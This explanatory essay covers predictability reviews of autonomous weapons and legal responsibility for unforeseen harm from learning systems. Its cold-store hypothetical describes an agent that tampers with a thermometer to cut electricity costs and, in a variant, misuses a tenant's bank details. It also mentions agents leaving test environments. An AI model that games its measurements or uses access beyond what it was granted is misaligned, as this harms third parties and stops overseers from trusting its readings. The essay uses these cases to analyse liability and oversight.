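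The ICRC told delegates that these measures set no maximum area or time, and that some require only that a user *can* impose a limit. It regards all of them as necessary, with details that vary from case to case. Canada replied, in effect, that they are options to choose from according to context, not cumulative obligations. Canada's position is reasonable where one measure can partly replace another. For example, a weapon that flies for two minutes needs a stop button less than one that flies for a day. But a short flight does not address a mistake in the library, so a reviewer who leaves out a measure should say what else deals with the same uncertainty.

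### The tests in US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to a United States working paper for the UN talks, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The policy also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). It applies from design to use, and a passage reproduced in Scharre's annotated copy (2023) extends it to guided munitions that can choose targets automatically.

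Under the 2023 version, testers must establish three things about a weapon. It must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else break off or ask the operator for further instructions. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including attacks on the wrong target.

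These tests require more than measuring accuracy on a firing range. An enemy facing a radar-seeking drone might realistically switch radars off, move them, or put a decoy transmitter on the roof of a hospital. Testers who used only cooperative radars in a desert would learn little about how the drone behaves in those situations. The test of time and area judges the weapon's behaviour against what its users intended, so a drone that hits a genuine enemy radar twenty kilometres outside its area has failed.

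Testers have to check a weapon again after it changes, including when the change comes from machine learning. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The exemption reflects how urgent such defence is and isn't evidence that the systems are easy to predict. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that air defence systems can be hard to predict.

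The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't state how often a weapon may fail. "Minimise" failures could mean one wrong attack in a hundred or one in a million, depending on the reader. The directive is also department policy, not a treaty, so the Pentagon can revise it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### One drone, two missions

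How much a person can anticipate depends on the mission as well as the weapon. The United States (2020) gave UN delegates the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends the missile to circle over an area and find a tank itself.

Suppose a reviewer is judging two proposed missions for a drone that works like Harpy. One is a ten-minute flight over open sea to attack the air defence radar of an enemy warship. The other is a six-hour flight over a town where the enemy has hidden a mobile radar. Both missions use the same hardware, software and library. In trials, the drone encountered civilian radars 3,000 times and never attacked one, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% per encounter.

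The reviewer begins with what the drone might attack by mistake. If one merchant ship is near the warship, the chance of a wrong attack is at most about 0.1%. If the town and its surroundings contain forty civilian radars, at an airport, a harbour and on boats, the bound rises to

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

and that assumes the drone encounters each of them once. In six hours it could pass them many times. The trials may also be a poor guide to the town, where buildings reflect radar signals.

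At sea, a more serious danger is a neutral country's warship with the same model of radar as the enemy's. The drone would attack it without any technical error. The reviewer has to ask naval intelligence which ships are in the area, because this can't be learned from trials with merchant radars.

The user also needs to anticipate the effects on people near a genuine target. At sea, these are the warship's crew and anyone in the water or on a vessel close by. A ship moving at 20 knots covers about 6 kilometres in ten minutes. If surveillance shows nothing else within 10 kilometres of the patrol area, no ordinary vessel can reach it during a ten-minute mission, and what the user knew at launch will stay true. The same ship covers 222 kilometres in six hours, so a clear sea at launch would guarantee very little for a mission of that length.

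In the town, the surroundings can change in minutes. Suppose that in each ten-minute period there is a 2% chance that enough civilians gather near the radar to make an attack on it unlawful. Over six hours, the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^{36} \approx 52\%$$

The user doesn't know whether the drone will strike before people arrive near the radar, while they are there or after they have left. The drone detects radar signals but not people, so it can't distinguish these cases. The enemy can also drive the radar from an empty field to a school playground, and the drone will follow the signal.

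Finally, the reviewer asks what happens if the drone finds nothing. Over the sea, it can dive into the water when its time runs out. Over the town, it has to leave while it still has enough fuel to reach a safe place, or its warhead will come down among houses.

The reviewer could reasonably approve the sea mission on four conditions: a check for neutral warships and hospital ships just before launch, a fixed patrol area, a single attack, and a timer that ends the flight after ten minutes. The approval would cover only that launch. The reviewer should refuse the town mission as proposed, because nobody can estimate at launch who will be beside the radar in the fifth hour.

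The reviewer might accept a different mission over the town. A crew could wait until another aircraft has located the radar in an empty compound, send the drone there for a few minutes, and require an operator to look at live video before it dives. The operator would then select the target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition and remove most of the need to forecast.

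The ICRC's proposal, the December text and the existing rules on civilian harm would probably lead to the same decision in each case. They are more likely to differ on an intermediate case, such as a one-hour flight along a coastal road with occasional traffic.

### How much predictability to demand

Supporters of an explicit ban argue that people cannot obey the law when using a weapon if they cannot foresee what it will do. A ban would also give governments a reason to reject a weapon while it is being designed, rather than leaving the decision to an officer with ten minutes to make it. But hardly any weapon is unpredictable in every situation, as the two drone missions show. The ICRC deals with this by covering both weapons designed so that people can't foresee their effects and weapons used in a way that has the same result. That is sensible, but for the second group the ban still depends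 on a judgement about each mission.

Russia sees no need for such a ban. Its delegate said in September that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of control. Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and was enough to decide the town case above. But the ICRC and Sari read the same rules and disagree about whether a machine may do any of the checking. If specialists differ on something so basic, thirty defence ministries will probably apply the rules differently. Austria gave this as a reason for wanting a common text.

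People also disagree about whether anyone has to understand how a weapon reaches its decisions. The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system, and are much less useful to its operators. A commander choosing where to send the radar drone needs to know which radars it mixes up, and good tests can reveal that even if nobody can follow its calculations. On this view, dropping "explainable" from the UN draft did much less damage than dropping "predictable" would have.

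Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, but an explanation can suggest what to test next. Suppose engineers find that the drone recognises radars by pulse rate alone. They can then check which civilian radars have the same pulse rate, and may find a dangerous confusion that 3,000 trials missed. Explanations are therefore worth demanding from the manufacturer before approval, even if the crew never sees them.

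Some people object that human soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misread maps and shoot at the wrong vehicle, and no commander can predict what each one will do. If a machine makes fewer such mistakes, refusing to use it because it isn't perfectly predictable could lead to more civilian deaths. This is a good argument for comparing a weapon with the realistic alternative, perhaps an artillery barrage, instead of with perfection.

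The argument is weaker for sending the drone over the town. A soldier who finds the radar in a playground can see the children and hold fire, so her commander doesn't have to predict whether they will be there. The drone can't make that judgement, and its user has to make it hours earlier with much less information. The December text also states that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

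All these positions leave open how predictable a weapon must be. The terms "adequately" and "sufficiently" imply a threshold without specifying it. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed to the UN experts that reliability be defined as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Definitions like these would at least let governments compare their test results.

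There shouldn't be a single acceptable chance of error for all weapons, because the acceptable chance depends on how many civilians an error would harm and on what the attack would achieve. A 1% chance of hitting the wrong object might be acceptable for a system that protects a crowded ship from incoming missiles, but indefensible for one that attacks trucks near a market. Sari would ideally like the UN experts to define human control and give detailed guidance on it. If they can't agree, he would leave it undefined, because he thinks a shallow definition would be worse than none.

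States could agree on a procedure long before they agree on how much risk is acceptable. Before each mission, the reviewer would write down the chance of a wrong strike, the number of civilians likely to be in range, the evidence for both figures and the highest risk the commander will accept. Afterwards, somebody would compare the forecasts with what happened. If reviewers gave a 1% chance of a wrong strike on each of 200 independent missions, they should expect about two wrong strikes. If the forecasts were right, the chance of eight or more would be about one in a thousand, so that result would give the commander good reason to tighten the limits before approving the next launch.

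## Assigning responsibility for behaviour nobody foresaw

A commander who counts too many wrong strikes can tighten the limits before the next launch, but that doesn't help the people already harmed. They or their families may want to know who is to blame and who will compensate them. These are separate questions, and both are hard to answer when a machine did something nobody involved expected.

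### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines an office-tower lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which turns out to be expensive. The manufacturer may have proved that the lift's average waiting times would eventually become as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use.

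Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, the two papers suggest the following reasoning.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what caused it.
2. The makers of a machine that learns during use can't predict or control its particular actions.
3. The machine's users can't either.
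4. The machine can't deserve blame, because it can't suffer punishment.
5. Nobody else had more knowledge or control than the makers and users.
6. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks people need learning machines for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis, so he asks for new moral and legal rules rather than for people to give the machines up. Sparrow goes further, arguing that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that it is therefore wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

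### How well the premises hold

The manufacturer could have prevented the lift from stranding the executive, even though nobody could have predicted it. A simple rule could override the learned program and send the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias also imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The designers might never have thought of galloping, but they could still have limited the robot's speed indoors. Makers can therefore often control the effects of a machine's actions even when they can't control each action, and they may deserve blame if they left out a limit that was easy to add.

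Matthias dismisses statistical forecasts as an answer because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But people can decide whether a risk is acceptable without a guarantee. A manufacturer that knows one wait in a thousand lasts more than twenty minutes has enough information to decide against selling the lift to a hospital.

People can also deserve blame for taking a risk without foreseeing how it would turn out. A farmer who lets a bull loose in a market is to blame if it injures someone, even though he couldn't predict whom. Johannes Himmelreich makes a related point about weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without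 a proper warning of their dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular wait, but it is the more useful point for somebody deciding whether to use a machine.

A machine may injure somebody even though its manufacturer tested it thoroughly, limited what it could do and warned its customers. If the remaining risk was worth taking, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Ordinary machines cause such accidents too. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, where nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

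In a 2022 article on responsibility gaps, Peter Königs asks those who argue that the gaps exist to explain more clearly when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. One answer is that learning machines could make blameless accidents common, and that companies might take more risks if nobody could blame them. That concern is reasonable, but making companies pay for the harm would remove much of the temptation to take those risks.

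Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) questions whether only people can be held responsible. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can include machines. For example, we can trace a harm to a flaw in a machine and correct the flaw. This stretches the word "responsibility" quite far, and correcting the machine doesn't pay for an injured person's medical care.

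Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues the opposite, that a machine only carries out a process a person started. He imagines an automatic car factory whose robots find a part missing and improvise a replacement. In his view the robots decided nothing, but he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the start button entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. That person may also not have chosen the robots.

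### Paying without being to blame

Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee causes by driving carelessly at work, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for injuries it causes, however good the cage was.

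Matthias notes that insurance can spread the cost of harm. If a delivery drone injures someone once in 10,000 flights, at an average cost of $200,000, a charge of $20 per flight would cover the injuries. Setting that charge requires an estimate of the injury rate, but not a prediction of which flight will go wrong.

### Blaming the nearest person

Too much blame can be as serious a problem as too little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

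The Tempe crash fits this description in part. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because she had not been watching the road, but she had not designed the car's software, and Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

A fair test of an operator's responsibility is whether an attentive, properly trained person in the same position could have prevented the harm. If a drone's pilot had too little warning to stop it in time, the pilot should not be blamed just for being there. Investigators should then look at whoever decided that having a pilot was a sufficient safeguard.

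### What negligence law expects people to foresee

A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In English law and the systems based on it, the exact event need not be foreseeable.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that oil on water would burn. The ship's operator therefore didn't have to pay for the fire damage, even though some damage from the sticky oil was foreseeable.

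In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won the case because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was not foreseeable.

In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. The cover reacted chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted, burning another man. The injured man lost his claim because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable. He was still burned by something known to be hot, so much depends on how broadly a court describes the danger.

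### An agent in a cold store

Suppose a company that runs a shared cold store tells a software agent to control the refrigeration and reduce the electricity bill. The agent discovers that it can recalibrate the thermometers, and it makes one read four degrees too cold. The compressors then run less, and $200,000 worth of a tenant's fish spoils. Nobody at the company had imagined that the agent would do this.

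The claim might fail if the tenant had to show that the company could have foreseen an agent tampering with a thermometer to save electricity. But if the tenant only has to show that a mistake in controlling refrigeration could let food get too warm, that is easy. The company's lawyer would cite *Doughty* and say that tampering is a different kind of accident from an ordinary fault. The tenant's lawyer would cite *Hughes* and probably has the better argument, since warm fish is the obvious danger in either case.

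Now suppose the agent used the tenant's stored bank details to buy cheap electricity. That is a different kind of harm, and a company that had given its agent control only over compressors might not have foreseen it. Misuse of bank details would be much easier to foresee if the company had let the agent read everyone's. The permissions a company grants therefore affect what it should expect, as do published incidents. After the 2026 disclosures about agents leaving their test environments, companies will find it harder to say they could not have imagined such behaviour.

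The tenant must also show a lack of reasonable care. Some American courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a separate thermometer with an alarm, which the agent can't adjust, costs $500 a year and would reliably prevent the loss. If there is a 1% chance each year that the fish will get too warm for any reason, the expected loss is $2,000, so the company should have bought the alarm. It couldn't have estimated the chance of tampering, but it didn't need to, because the same alarm also protects against broken compressors and careless staff.

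Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, are less optimistic about foreseeability. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable. The cold store example suggests that this claim overstates the problem when a strange action leads to a familiar harm. The claim is more convincing when the harm is new, or when no affordable precaution would have prevented it.

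Responsibility is also hard to assign when the relevant knowledge is spread among several companies. The developer of the underlying model may know that it sometimes manipulates measurements. The company that adapted it for refrigeration knows that it can reach the thermometers, and the owner of the cold store knows that the store holds fish. Reed and colleagues point out that such companies often don't share what they know, partly for commercial reasons. They propose keeping the user as the main responsible party but taking account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which supplies AI systems, funded their research, though the proposal would increase suppliers' responsibilities.

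### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Contract law raises a similar question about knowledge. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when programs make a trade that no person would have expected.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, which means it constantly offered to buy and sell so that others could trade easily. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to its quoting program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran low.

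B2C2, another trader on the exchange, used a program that based its prices on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, the company director who wrote it, had given it a fallback price for times when there were too few orders. He first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally 10. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of orders caused Quoine's software to flag two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

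Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that this occurs when one party is wrong about a fundamental term of a contract and the other knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the trial judge considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. Boonen knew that it would quote a price of 10 bitcoin if the order book emptied. The judge accepted that Boonen had not seen a real possibility of anyone paying this, and that he mainly wanted to keep the program running.

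Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a four-judge majority rejected Quoine's appeal on breach of contract but reversed a separate finding that it had broken a trust. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* says the majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of this. They also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract. If he had learned on 18 April that the orders were running out and had left the program on to profit from it, the result might have been different.

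The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have allowed Quoine to reverse them. This approach is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but traders would be less sure whether a trade at a price three times too high was final.

Boonen's failure to foresee the trades helped his company. If he had expected them and tried to profit from somebody's mistake, B2C2 could have lost the case. A rule like this gives programmers a reason not to think too hard about unusual situations, although asking what they *should* have known partly corrects that.

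### What changes when nobody wrote the rule

The court relied on B2C2's program being deterministic. It took this to mean that the program did only what its author had programmed and could not develop its own responses. That is true of a handwritten program, but not necessarily of a learned system. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for example, give the same advice for the same input, but no programmer chose the advice for each input.

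RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the programmer's knowledge mattered because trading programs like the one in the case stay within limits the programmer sets. The developer of a learned trading program may know its goal, training data and test results, but not what price it will quote when the market has no other orders. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind would count for such a program.

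The best candidate is probably the company that chose to use the program, judged by what it knew or should have known up to the time of the trade. If the company had seen tests showing that the program quotes absurd prices when orders run out, and used it anyway, it could hardly claim ignorance. But a developer might not have shared those tests. A court could also follow Mance and ask what a reasonable trader would have thought.

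Reed and colleagues describe another approach, from a United Nations model law on automated contracts. The law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way its user didn't intend. This protects people who reasonably rely on a machine's offer, but it works less well when the other party is also a machine and no person sees the offer.

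### The EU's new rules on defective products

Someone injured by a robot may have no contract to sue under and no way to prove negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets them claim compensation if they prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or could have foreseen the event. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

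Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. When courts judge a product's safety, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

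For Matthias's galloping robot pet, this largely closes the legal gap. The child's family could argue that people are entitled to expect a toy not to run into children hard enough to injure them. If the cause was software that remained under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by saying that the robot learned to gallop after it left the factory.

The directive doesn't cover every loss, though. The executive in the lift lost only money, so he would have no claim. The cold store's tenant couldn't claim for the fish either, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Somebody who ate the fish and fell ill could claim if they could prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the illness.

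Outsiders have difficulty proving that a learned system is defective, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

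It is less clear what safety people are entitled to expect from a machine that does better than a person on average. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but one could still injure someone through a mistake that a careful human would never make. A good average doesn't rule out a defect in the car, and courts will have to decide how much weight to give that average.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

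Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Under the new directive, the relevant period runs from when the product went on the market until it left the manufacturer's control. A company that starts selling a robot in 2027 and keeps updating it until 2030 therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew in 2027.

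The test is objective. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that an earlier version of this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What a particular manufacturer knew, or what others in its industry usually checked, is not decisive.

An English case from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, suggests that the maker of a learned system would often fail if it argued in its defence that it couldn't have tested ten billion sequences of actions. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but, for part of that time, had no test to identify which. The High Court rejected the defence that nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag, because the risk was known.

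By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that knows agents sometimes manipulate measurements couldn't use the defence just because it couldn't predict when its own agent would do so. The defence would be more likely to succeed for a kind of failure that no researcher had described or could have found. But the English decision concerned the older directive and doesn't bind courts in the EU.

National law can also remove the defence. Under the previous directive, from 1985, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep existing exceptions, but they can add new ones only for particular product categories, and only if doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. The same robot injury could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not another, and a manufacturer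 should check each country's current law before relying on the defence.

### American proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to make AI developers pay for unforeseen harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors emphasised penalties for breaking the bill's safety rules when they announced its outline (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such penalties may deter companies, but they don't compensate victims.

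Liability for unintended actions would cover the cases where foreseeability is hard to prove. The tenant could sue the model's developer without showing that anybody should have expected the tampering. Lawmakers would have to specify whose intentions count, since a user may intend something the developer doesn't. They would also need a way to divide the cost. If the owner of the cold store needlessly gave the agent access to the thermometers, making the developer pay for everything would seem unfair.

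Other proposals would require different amounts of foresight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, so courts would probably have to ask what a reasonable firm would have foreseen. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

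The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a stricter model law for US states. It would let victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models claim compensation without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The institute's companion bill would allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole amount from any one of the companies responsible. If the company that adapted the cold store's agent went bankrupt, the tenant could still recover all $200,000 from the developer.

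Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for failures that negligence law might excuse. It could also discourage useful products, or make a developer pay for dangers that only the user could have reduced. A rule that divides the final cost between companies according to what each could have prevented is therefore better than one that always puts the whole cost on the developer.

### When companies prefer not to know

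Regulators can punish a company even if no victim sues. Reed and colleagues report that a system used by the Dutch tax authority wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued in its defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever decides to use such a system and act on its output takes on responsibility by doing so.

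An absolute duty seems to remove the problem of foresight, since the company has to achieve the required result whatever its machine does. In practice, Reed and colleagues think, regulators are more lenient. They publish guidance, expect companies to manage risks rather than eliminate them, and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. The resulting standard is somewhere between reasonable care and an absolute duty.

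Careful monitoring can then count against a company, because it produces evidence that the company knew about a danger. Reed and colleagues warn that companies will prefer not to know about a danger if they would learn of it too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible. The EU directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence partly corrects this. Regulators could go further by treating a failure to monitor as a breach and reducing penalties for companies that report faults promptly.

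### Records to keep

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. Good records make this easier only if people create them before the harm occurs. The owner of the cold store could keep the following records.

| Record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
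|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | The agent may change compressor speeds but nothing else | Was the machine doing something its users had not approved? |
| Test results, including failures | In 3 of 200 trials, the agent altered a reading | Did anyone know about this kind of failure? |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and permissions in use on each date | Did an update introduce the fault? |
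| Logs | Every reading and command, with the time | What happened first, and could a person have stopped it? |
| Named decision-makers | The operations manager approved access to the thermometers on 3 March after reading the tests | Who accepted the risk, and what did they know? |

The agent must not be able to edit the logs, or it could hide its tampering as easily as it changed the thermometer. The logs should record what the agent did, not only its explanations. The owner should keep old versions of the software, where the supplier allows it, so investigators can reproduce the events.

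Some records have to come from suppliers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a proposal to protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish information such as known failure modes and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. A buyer can ask for the same information in a contract without waiting for a law. But giving developers full immunity in return for disclosure would be a bad deal for a third party like the tenant, who never saw the documents and had no say in choosing the agent.

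Companies often don't name the people who make decisions. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which found that many online services had not clearly said who was responsible for their risk assessments. British financial rules already make certain senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's work, and a company could do the same for each machine it uses. The person it names needs the authority and money to refuse or stop the machine's use, because otherwise the company has only decided in advance who will be blamed.
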